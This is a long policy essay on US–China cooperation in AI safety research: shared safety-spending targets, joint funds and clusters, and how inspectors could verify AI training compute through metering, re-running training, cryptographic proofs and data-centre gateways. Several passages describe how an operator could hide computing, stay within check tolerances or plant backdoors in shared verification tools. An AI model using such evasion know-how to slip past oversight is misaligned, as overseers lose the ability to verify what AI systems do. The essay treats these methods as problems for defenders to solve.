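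The comparison with AI is weakest in that American engineers already had a working lock to share, whereas the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to ensure that AI stays safe as it becomes more powerful, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out. Rivals would therefore have to do much of the research together or in parallel, and nobody can predict what else they will discover.

AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the systems they make safe. Engineers could add an early lock to a weapon without changing the explosive inside, whereas training on human feedback changes the model's own weights, affecting its capabilities as well as its behavior. The closest equivalents in AI are controls outside the model, such as a switch that cuts off an agent's internet access. People can explain a switch in general terms, but passing on a method that depends on training data and long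 experience takes repeated conversations, and each one adds to the risk of revealing sensitive information.

Even sharing nuclear locks may have carried a risk, because a government that trusts its locks can spread weapons among more units with less fear that an officer will use one without permission. The United States accepted that possibility because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been worse. An American official could make the same argument for sharing a technique that keeps Chinese AI agents under control, but she would have to compare the danger of an accident with the advantage China would gain from more dependable agents.

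American and Chinese nuclear scientists later worked together on harder problems. Between 1994 and 1999, their laboratories exchanged techniques for storing and monitoring nuclear material. The scientists agreed on security guidelines beforehand and mostly shared procedures and abstract techniques rather than specific designs. The exchange ended in 1999, the year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets in the Cox Report. Careful rules can therefore limit leaks and still fail to protect a programme from suspicion.

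American and Chinese experts still meet on nuclear security, though their governments have stopped working together on it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held a Track 2 dialogue with two Chinese organisations outside Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026, according to NTI (2026). The host was a centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Research that already crosses the border

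American and Chinese scientists work together on AI without needing a diplomatic meeting. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in a decade, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). That figure covers all AI research. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead in data up to 2022. But American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

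In these figures, a safety paper with American, Chinese and British authors counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding the country totals would overstate the number of joint papers. The figures also omit work that companies keep to themselves, including much of what a government would want to protect.

Cooperation has probably become less common since then. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* says that joint work by American and Chinese scientists has begun to decline overall, although their joint papers in leading journals remain among the most cited in the world. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports a similar separation in a database of more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies. China's share of that research rose from 13% in 2005 to nearly 40%, so its scientists may now have less need of American partners.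 Both analyses cover much more than AI safety, where the trend could be different.

Joint research already takes place, but that does not show it is harmless. The American company Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, whose shortcuts between layers made it practical to train much deeper models. Bucknall and colleagues say the work greatly advanced the frontier of deep learning, and developers in both countries benefited.

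Scientists from different countries have also agreed on what to study without doing the experiments together. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga (2026) call the report's second edition, a review of published research, the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. A related series of meetings in Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and an updated edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Both list certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification mechanisms as subjects on which competitors could cooperate, but they cite Bucknall and colleagues for this, so they don't independently confirm that paper.

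The 2025 edition describes the common ground as research that developers would find it in their own interest to share widely, while the 2026 edition describes it as research on which they could collaborate with "minimal downside risks". A topic can meet one standard but not the other. For example, a developer might gain from sharing a sensitive test with a rival if the test prevented an accident, even though sharing it carried considerable risk.

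### How much to spend on safety

At their first meeting in October 2023, the IDAIS scientists called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion, according to the text that Wasil and Durgin quote. On the most natural reading, a company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research would put at least $3 billion of that into safety, and a government that spends $300 million would put in at least $100 million.

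A common minimum for safety spending would appeal to competitors because none would lose its place if all of them met it. A developer that moves a third of its budget to safety may otherwise fall behind rivals that do not. Each would want some assurance that the others had kept the promise.

It is hard to decide what counts as safety research. Suppose a company spends 10% of its research budget on detecting anomalies and 25% on training with human feedback. If both count, the company is at 35% and has met the target without changing anything. If only anomaly detection counts, it is at 10% and must more than triple its safety spending. Neither answer is quite right, because training with human feedback makes models safer but also improves the product. A Track 2 group could propose a compromise, such as counting half the cost of methods that also make models much more capable. The group could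 test its rules on published papers, so nobody would need to describe a company's current projects.

Reporting how much a company spends on safety can disclose more than discussing the spending rule. If a company says it met the one-third minimum by spending $2 billion on safety, rivals can work out that its total research budget is at most $6 billion. If they also think it spent no more than the minimum, they can estimate the total at about $6 billion. An outside accountant could confirm the share without disclosing the amounts.

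### Parallel funds, a joint fund and a shared cluster

The IDAIS scientists have also called for national or global funds for research on safety and verification. The choice between national and global funds greatly affects what sensitive technology is exposed. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" to mean pursuing common goals separately and "collaboration" to mean pursuing them jointly. By these definitions, parallel national funds with shared priorities are coordination, while a joint fund and a shared computing cluster are collaboration.

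| Arrangement | What the other side learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel funds with shared priorities | The priorities and the published results | A sudden change in priorities hints at a new discovery |
| Joint fund | Unpublished ideas in the applications | Reviewers take ideas home, including ones the fund rejected |
| Shared computing cluster | The experiments, and any code or models that users bring | Someone misuses the chips or tampers with the system |

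Parallel funds expose the least information because each government chooses its own researchers, keeps their applications at home and decides what to publish. The Carnegie Endowment favours a similar approach, arguing that it matters far more for both countries to get better at building AI safely than for them to agree to do the same things. It would also have them share limited information about emerging threats and good practice in detecting and reducing dangerous capabilities. The advice on detection needs the most care because it may include methods for eliciting those capabilities.

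Separate funds will sometimes pay for the same work twice, but the repetition has some value because a Chinese team that repeats an American experiment gives Chinese officials a result they can trust. The US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which the two governments announced in 2009, is an example of a common programme with parallel funding. The governments agreed on the subjects, and each country funded its own researchers.

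A joint fund could support projects that neither country would pay for alone, such as experiments on how American and Chinese AI agents interact. But a joint review panel would see every applicant's unpublished ideas, including those in the applications it rejects. To reduce this risk, each country could screen its own applications before passing any to the panel, and the fund could accept only projects that use open-weight models and publish their results.

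A fund run by two governments would also face political resistance in Washington. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that US policy now treats American AI as a strategic export rather than a risk for many countries to govern together. Critics could describe the fund as a step towards global governance, even though only two governments would run it. Parallel funds would avoid most of this criticism because neither government would have to give money or authority to a common body.

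A shared computing cluster would be the most ambitious form of cooperation. Some safety experiments require very large models, and few universities can afford the computers to run them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could pool their resources, as they do for the particle physics laboratory CERN, and that researchers would trust results more if they trusted the machines that produced them. However, the same chips can be used to train a model for hacking, and a partner could install a backdoor in the software. Building the cluster on a country's existing infrastructure might also reveal sensitive details about that infrastructure.

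Bucknall and colleagues think a rival is unlikely to gain a large secret advantage on a shared system, because the other partners can see what it does there. This is a good argument about the computers but a weaker one about knowledge, since researchers can apply what they learn on the cluster at home, where nobody is watching. The visibility also has a drawback, because anyone who can watch for misuse can also see which experiments another country's scientists consider worth running.

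INTELSAT, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, shared its technology more selectively. Its members could build and operate ground stations, but the consortium kept satellite launches centralised because a country could use a launch site for military purposes. Foreign researchers could similarly be allowed to run approved experiments on a cluster remotely, without receiving the hardware or full control of the system. Even remote access to advanced chips could raise questions under export rules.

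Large joint facilities are also slow to build. ITER, the international fusion project, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and they noted that private companies were on track to overtake it. A delay of even two years could leave an AI cluster with chips too old for experiments on current models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a staged plan from 2025, calls for funding international safety research first and investing in shared research infrastructure later, just before a formal international agreement.

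Until then, each country could repeat the other's published safety experiments on its own computers. If the governments later wanted to build a small shared cluster, Bucknall and colleagues suggest using it to test ways to prove what a set of chips has been used for. An agreement to limit AI would depend on those methods, so they would be useful even if the cluster never produced an important safety result.

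## Research on verifying each other's claims

A government is unlikely to limit its own AI if it can't check that its rival is doing the same. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites his answer as an example of the doubt that one country can safely hold back alone. Better ways to verify what each country does would weaken that doubt, and rivals can do much of the research on verification together without exposing sensitive technology.

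### Confirming a claim and finding something out

If a company says that it trained a model on a particular collection of books, an inspector only needs to learn whether that is true. Without such a claim, the inspector has to search through everything to find out what the company used for training, and may learn about sources and methods that the company wanted to keep private.

Bucknall and colleagues draw this distinction, which largely explains why they consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals. A method for confirming how much computing a training run used does not make the model stronger. The two sides can also restrict the checks to facts they both already know. One exception is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. It could uncover properties that even the developers had not noticed. This exception matters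 little for now because those methods don't yet work on large language models.

An inspector who is only allowed to confirm claims can still find out sensitive information by asking many questions. Suppose a country has up to 1,024,000 advanced chips. The inspector asks whether it has fewer than 512,000. If the answer is yes, the inspector asks whether it has fewer than 256,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers give the number to within 1,000. Governments should agree on the questions in advance and limit how many an inspector may ask.

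Jointly researching a verification method also reveals much less than using it later. Researchers can develop a check using an open-weight model, public data and rented chips, but a government that adopts the check lets its rival learn something about a real data centre. Participants in a Track 2 meeting can write the procedure, publish the code and let their governments decide whether to adopt it.

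### What an inspector has to establish

Two surveys from July 2025 set out how countries could verify an agreement on AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious work. Five of its authors also helped write the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

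Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the job into four tasks. An inspector must confirm that:

- the declared models came from the declared training;
- those models have the properties the rules require, such as a particular result on a safety test;
- the known data centres did nothing else;
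- there are no hidden data centres.

A cheater will exploit whichever task the inspector does worst. If the inspector would catch a violation 90% of the time in three of the tasks and 20% of the time in the fourth, the cheater has a 20% chance of being caught. Checks at known sites cannot reveal hidden ones, so governments would still need satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers. The RAND paper also covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and smaller ones could escape notice.

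Most of the recent technical work concerns three methods for known sites.

| Method | What the inspector learns | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Counting computation | Roughly how much computing the site did, and usually how many chips it has | The model, the data and the code |
| Re-running parts of the training | Whether those parts match the developer's account | The data and weights, but only if the inspector can't read what the checking computer reads |
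| Proofs that conceal the data | Whether one stated claim is true | Everything the claim does not itself imply |

### Counting the computing

The operator of a data centre first declares how many chips it has and what they did. The inspector then estimates how much they could have done and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. Suppose a site has 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can do up to 312 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training. Chips rarely reach their top speed in practice, so assume that they averaged 40% of it for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

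100,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just under 10²⁶, the level above which developers had to report a model under a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. If the operator declares only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, it has to explain the difference. The chips may have stood idle, worked less efficiently than the inspector assumed, or trained a second model.

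The inspector would rather measure the chips' activity than take the operator's word for it. The operator's software can't alter the readings of a power meter outside the chips, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, because the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector has further access, for example to re-run the declared work. The researchers tested a single type of chip, and not in a working data centre. Baker was also the lead author of the RAND paper, which had proposed such sensors.

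American and Chinese researchers could build meters together without revealing much. They would need more care when predicting how much work a set of chips should do, because companies compete on that efficiency. An engineer who explains how her company reaches 50% of its chips' top speed when others reach 40% teaches her listeners to train models 25% faster. Researchers can avoid this by calibrating their predictions on older chips and published training runs.

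### Re-running parts of the training

To check that a model came from the declared data, an inspector can repeat small parts of its training. The method uses hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The check has five steps:

1. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals during training.
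2. It gives the inspector hashes of those copies, the data and the code.
3. The inspector picks some of the intervals at random.
4. The developer supplies the saved copies from the start and end of each chosen interval, with the data it used in between, and the inspector checks them against the hashes.
5. The inspector repeats the training from the first copy and sees whether it arrives at the second.

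The order matters because the developer has to commit before it knows which intervals the inspector will pick. *OVIG* (2026) follows this order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) addresses the amount of storage needed, which becomes impractical for large models. Its method divides the training steps and the model's layers into blocks, saves only what lies on the boundaries, and recomputes the rest when an auditor asks.

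The inspector does not have to repeat much of the training. If a developer has falsified a share p of the intervals and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false interval is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the developer falsifies 1% of the intervals, 100 checks have a 63% chance of catching it and 300 checks have a 95% chance. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same formula to records of a data centre's traffic, where 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching misreporting of 0.1%.

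The formula assumes that the inspector can recognise a false interval. Repeating the same training on other machines can give slightly different numbers, so she has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a cheater could try to stay within that tolerance. The RAND paper lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. It also warns that an inspector might be able to confirm that 90% of a model's training data follows a rule, but not that all of it does. This is a serious limitation for weapons risks, since a small set of documents could teach a model something dangerous.

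Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to real use, because whoever repeats the training handles the model's weights and data. Even hashes can reveal that a developer used, for example, a public collection of books, because an inspector could hash the same collection and look for a match. The developer should therefore add random characters to its files before hashing them. *OVIG* avoids part of the problem by assuming that the training task is public. A Track 2 research project could do the same with an open model whose makers have already published its data and training recipe. The participants should not use their employers' recipes, even to make the check more realistic.

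### Proofs that conceal the data

Cryptographers can prove that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Suppose a colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball, which look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. A woman who can see colour then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be guessing, and she would get 20 rounds right only about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

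Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. A developer could in principle use one to show that hidden data produced a hidden model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later ask for the result of a particular calculation on the hidden material. Such proofs are still prototypes, because training takes far more computation than answering a single question, and each training step depends on the ones before it.

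Hardware could deliver something similar sooner. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, then signs a record of which program it ran. Nvidia's recent chips already support this. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them, without any of them having to show its data to the others. At a Track 2 meeting, British participants could explain how the demonstration worked without mentioning what they tested.

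Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial systems and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

Adding better checks to the chips themselves would take several years and might require help from Nvidia and Huawei, according to Harack and colleagues. It would also be the worst choice for a joint project, because the engineers would have to discuss some of the most closely guarded chip designs in either country. Devices outside the chips are a better choice because they can use older, simpler parts and don't depend on how the AI chip works.

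Cankaya and colleagues have designed one such device, a gateway that sits where a data centre's cables meet the outside world. It hashes the data passing through and sends the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter gives a copy of that signal to the operator, who can check that nothing else is leaving. Where the gateway needs random numbers, the two sides produce them together. In a simple version, each side picks a number, commits to it with a hash and then reveals it, and they combine the two. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control the result, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other.

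The gateway can't stop hidden computing inside the building, but it would make it hard to send the results out through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Building one would be a suitable joint project, since the team could connect it to a small university cluster running an open-weight model.

Using the gateway on a secret model would also require a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues propose one that both sides build and guard. The operator would send it the original data, the centre would check the data against the earlier hashes and run an agreed test, and only the result would come out. The inspector could keep the test's contents secret too, so that the developer couldn't train a model just to pass it. The facility does not exist yet, and Harack and colleagues list a realistic plan for it among the research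 still to be done.

### What the Joint Verification Experiment measured

American and Soviet scientists tried out their instruments at each other's nuclear test sites before their governments had settled how to verify a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had still not ratified it in 1988. The Reagan administration argued that distant seismic instruments could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. It preferred CORRTEX, a more intrusive method that uses a cable buried near the explosion. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and electrical pulses show how quickly the cable shortens. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that a bigger explosion sends out a faster initial shock wave.

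On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hosts measured the same explosions, so the two sides could compare results. The governments had agreed that each explosion should be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, later used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet one at 113 kilotons. Their estimate fell within the agreed range and required no site visit, which weakened the case for more intrusive on-site measurement. However, one explosion could not settle how accurate seismic estimates were in general.

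In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol that allowed measurements at each other's larger tests. It also let the hosts install equipment to keep the visitors' cables from picking up signals that could reveal the weapon's design. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed and after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

Unofficial cooperation had started earlier, in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. A Track 2 group could do something similar for AI. A Chinese university could train an open model on a small cluster without saying how much computing it used, and American and British visitors could estimate the amount with their own instruments. If the true figure was 1.0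 × 10²² operations and the visitors estimated 1.3 × 10²², everyone would learn that the method gave a figure 30% too high in that case. The teams could then swap roles.

AI computing is harder to measure than an explosion because an operator has more control over how it shows up on a meter. Nobody was trying to deceive the visitors in 1988, so a realistic AI experiment would need a second round in which the hosts try to hide extra computing.

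### Deciding how sharp the picture should be

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed only certified sensors on observation flights and limited ordinary cameras to a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. An analyst could tell a tank from a truck but couldn't read a number plate. The observed country could also insist on supplying the aircraft.

An AI agreement could set its own limit in the same way. A meter might report only whether a training run had used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, or more. The run of 9.7 × 10²⁵ in the earlier example would fall in the middle band, and the inspector could not distinguish it from a run a fifth of the size. The agreement would also have to limit how often the meter reports. If the meter reported the band daily and the running total passed 10²⁵ on the tenth day, the inspector could work out that the site was doing about 10²⁴ operations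 a day.

Limits on the sensors don't settle every dispute. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over certain areas, and Russia left the following year.

### Backdoors in shared tools

A partner in a joint project to build a verification tool could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. This might be harder for the other partner to spot than ordinary spying, because the tool would appear to work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying substantial rewards to people who find flaws. Anyone in either country could then examine the code, including experts who distrust the project.

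Open development has its own weaknesses. In 2024 Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program used on many computers. He became suspicious because logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should have. The culprit had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. Part of the backdoor was in the packages people downloaded but not in the public source code. Each side should therefore do its own build from the public source code and compare the result with the other side's.

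Devices need another safeguard, since a factory may not follow the published design. The two sides could order more than they need and take some apart. If a manufacturer has tampered with 5 devices in a batch of 20 and inspectors open 10 at random, they will miss all five less than 2% of the time. If only one device has been tampered with, they will miss it half the time. This works for simple devices but not for advanced AI chips, because according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

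Rewards won't attract every expert either. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may keep it for later use, and a visitor who demonstrates an unusually clever attack may reveal how good her country is at hacking. The contest should therefore be open to the public rather than held at the meeting. Harack and colleagues also suggest running two independent checks side by side. If each misses 20% of violations, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only 4% of violations would escape both. Two tools written by the same team are unlikely to be that independent.

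### What inspectors see on site

An inspector who comes to count chips will also see the cameras, locks and guards, and may learn which equipment has known weaknesses. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as a real risk of some verification procedures. Automated checks reduce it because the two sides can read every line of a program beforehand to make sure it records only what they agreed, while they can't limit what an inspector remembers.

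Automated verification still requires some human access. The system proposed by Harack and colleagues assumes that both sides have inspected all the hardware and continue to monitor it, so someone has to enter the building at least once. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. An agreement reached soon would therefore probably rely more on inspections, and expose more about site security, than one reached after several years of research, which is a good reason to begin the research early.

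Governments can prepare for inspections by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Unofficial groups could draft the inspection rules, such as which rooms visitors may enter and which equipment hosts may cover, and rehearse them at a university computing centre, so they don't need to see a real site.

### Whether transparency serves containment

Kimmel warns that China may see proposed AI deals as a covert way to contain its rise, and that it hesitates to offer the transparency arms control requires. He compares China's position on AI with its nuclear policy, where it seems to be trying to catch up instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

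The suspicion has some basis. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so an inspection that counted the chips in China would also show how well the restrictions were working and whether smugglers had evaded them. In 2025, American legislators proposed requiring exported chips to include a way to check their location. That July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

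A verification system could be designed to be less useful for containment. Inspectors could report whether a site had crossed an agreed limit without revealing how many chips it had or where they came from. The same rules would apply to American data centres. The RAND paper advises caution with tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, for instance by shutting chips down, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action. China would have particular reason to insist on this approval if the chips were American.

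None of this guarantees that Beijing would accept inspections, but the research can proceed without that guarantee. Bucknall and colleagues argue that rivals are more likely to trust tools they developed together, and that joint work can make the tools compatible with each side's hardware. Chinese engineers who took part could make sure that a meter or gateway worked with Huawei's chips and reported nothing beyond what the published design allowed. If they stayed away, China might later have to choose between a system Americans had designed and no agreement.

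## Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities to third parties

Even if the United States and China could verify limits on each other's AI, a terrorist group might still get a dangerous model from somewhere else. Both governments want to keep such models away from terrorists, criminals and reckless developers in other countries. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent promised a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander).

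Guest and Williams define the topic this narrowly and call it non-proliferation. They expect that discussing it would reduce the spread of dangerous AI overall, even if the United States and China learned a little from each other. That is plausible but uncertain, because any leak would happen at the meeting, while the benefit depends on governments and companies acting on the discussion later.

### The separate dispute over chips

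The US controls on chips and chip-making machines are meant to hold back China itself, so Chinese participants may suspect that "non-proliferation" is another name for these controls. Guest and Williams left the controls out of their brief because they were unsure whether discussing them would be productive. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep the controls out of the risk talks, and note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls, agrees.

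Chip export controls are hard to avoid in these talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the 2024 Geneva meeting turned to political and trade concerns, and the new official dialogue began as part of trade talks. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again. AsiaOne reported that the new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Chips and export controls were still among the main disputes at the summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

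In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, and her advice would mostly constrain Washington. The United States could follow it without giving up its controls, because the advice concerns timing. More simply, the chair of an unofficial group can refer any question about chips to the economic talks, where the governments already discuss chips, according to Kimmel.

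### Measures that people can safely explain

Guest and Williams suggest discussing only those non-proliferation measures that don't become easier to bypass when people know them in detail. Good ciphers have this property. Anyone can read how AES, a cipher that banks and governments use, scrambles a message, but nobody can feasibly unscramble it without the key. A guard's patrols, by contrast, become easier to avoid if a burglar reads the timetable.

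| Measure | What participants can discuss | What would help someone get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication norms | Which details researchers should withhold, and who decides | The withheld details |
| Access without the weights | Who should get access, and what they must prove first | The signs that lead a developer to ban a user |
| Screening of DNA orders | Which companies should screen, and how they check customers | The sequences that the software misses |
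| Checks on people who rent AI chips | Whether sellers should check at all | How sellers recognise a front company |
| Protection of model weights | Which attackers a company should be able to stop | The layout and gaps of its real defences |

Participants can discuss publication norms, the conventions about what researchers publish, delay or leave out, without revealing the information those norms protect. If a journal asks scientists to withhold the training data of a model that can design toxins, knowing about the rule doesn't give anyone the data. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. A Track 2 group could learn from this decision by debating what evidence would have justified stopping the next release, using only public information.

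Structured access lets people use a model without receiving its weights, for example through a website. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. It can also start with a few trusted users and admit more as it learns about the risks, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Guest and Williams think that people could discuss good practice in structured access without making the restrictions easier to evade. This is true of rules about who gets access, but less so of the methods a developer uses to spot criminals among its customers.

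Whether a topic is safe to discuss can also depend on who is at the meeting, as with checks on customers who rent chips. A check that stops a criminal from renting chips to train a hacking model can also stop a Chinese company from using restricted chips abroad. If an American explains to Chinese colleagues how sellers detect front companies, she may help Chinese companies evade the export controls. The same discussion would be much less risky at a meeting of American and British officials.

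### Common standards for protecting weights

Companies have to keep secret how they guard their models' weights, but Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could still develop common standards. They suggest joint research on cryptography for very large weight files, and on ways for outsiders to confirm that a company's security is adequate without accessing the weights. They also propose common specifications for connecting hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that hold secret keys.

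Bucknall and colleagues cite international standards for cryptographic equipment as a precedent. Countries agreed on what a secure device must do, but each built its own. An AI standard could similarly require that an intruder with one employee's password cannot copy the weights, and let each company decide how to achieve this. Specifying the result rather than the product would also make it harder for a country to write a standard that favours its own manufacturers, which Bucknall and colleagues say is a common problem in standard-setting.

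A 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues provides a useful public vocabulary by defining five levels of security, each based on the attackers a company should be able to stop. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable states. A US–China group could work on the third level, because each country benefits if criminals can't steal from the other's companies. At the fifth level, American companies are defending themselves partly against China, so American participants would be teaching China about defenses meant to stop it.

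The division is imperfect, since a defence that slows criminals may also slow spies. Participants should also discuss what each security level requires, but not which level their employers have reached. An engineer who says her company hopes to reach the third level next year reveals that a well-organised criminal group could probably steal the company's model weights now.

### Weapons in the hands of non-state groups

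The governments' interests align most clearly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2004 the United States, the United Kingdom and China all voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to adopt laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An organiser can base the agenda on that resolution, so that no participant reveals a new concern by proposing the subject. Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation and suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. She also proposes that the governments identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities.

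Participants can use public history to discuss how an attack might come about. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money. It killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. Participants could ask whether AI would have removed the obstacles the sect faced, such as missing knowledge or a lack of laboratory skill. They should only name the obstacles, because explaining how to overcome them would help someone make a weapon. AI probably matters less for nuclear weapons, since attackers would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

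DNA screening is a more practical topic. Scientists can order custom DNA by post, and many of the companies that make it compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has set common screening rules for its members, which include companies operating in the United States and China. But not every supplier belongs, and a buyer refused by one company can try others. A Chinese rule requiring every supplier to screen orders would therefore protect Americans too, and vice versa. Participants could also compare American and Chinese rules with the screening guidance that the British government published in 2024.

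In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft found that AI tools could rewrite the genetic sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publication, and the updated software caught about 97% of the rewritten sequences most likely to produce working toxins. The researchers published the finding but left the sensitive data with a non-profit organisation that decides who may see it. A Track 2 group can discuss the weakness, the fix and the arrangement for controlling access to the data, but it has no reason to discuss the sequences that still get through.

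Participants should also keep tests of a model's weapons knowledge out of the talks. The questions may reveal which steps experts consider hardest, and the correct answers can serve as instructions. Participants can still discuss how to vet the people who write such tests.

### Repairing shared software

American and Chinese hospitals, banks and power companies rely on much of the same open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect. Repairing a flaw in that software therefore protects both countries. AI models can now find many such flaws, so the two countries could use these models to help repair the software before criminals attack it.

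Someone could exploit a flaw between its discovery and its repair. Suppose an AI model finds 500 flaws in a program whose volunteer maintainers can repair 10 a week. Repairing them all will take 50 weeks, so anyone who sees the full list at the start will have almost a year to exploit the flaws that remain. If the two countries report twice as many flaws without providing more engineers, the repairs will take twice as long. They would do more good by offering engineers, money and tested repairs.

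A software flaw remains dangerous after a fix is released, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find it, and many people install updates late. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted British hospitals two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited. The attackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of.

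China's reporting rules make joint work harder. Since September 2021, companies that make software and other network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid people to give details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry was sharing such reports with bodies linked to China's intelligence service. If those bodies learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it, they may be able to use it for spying.

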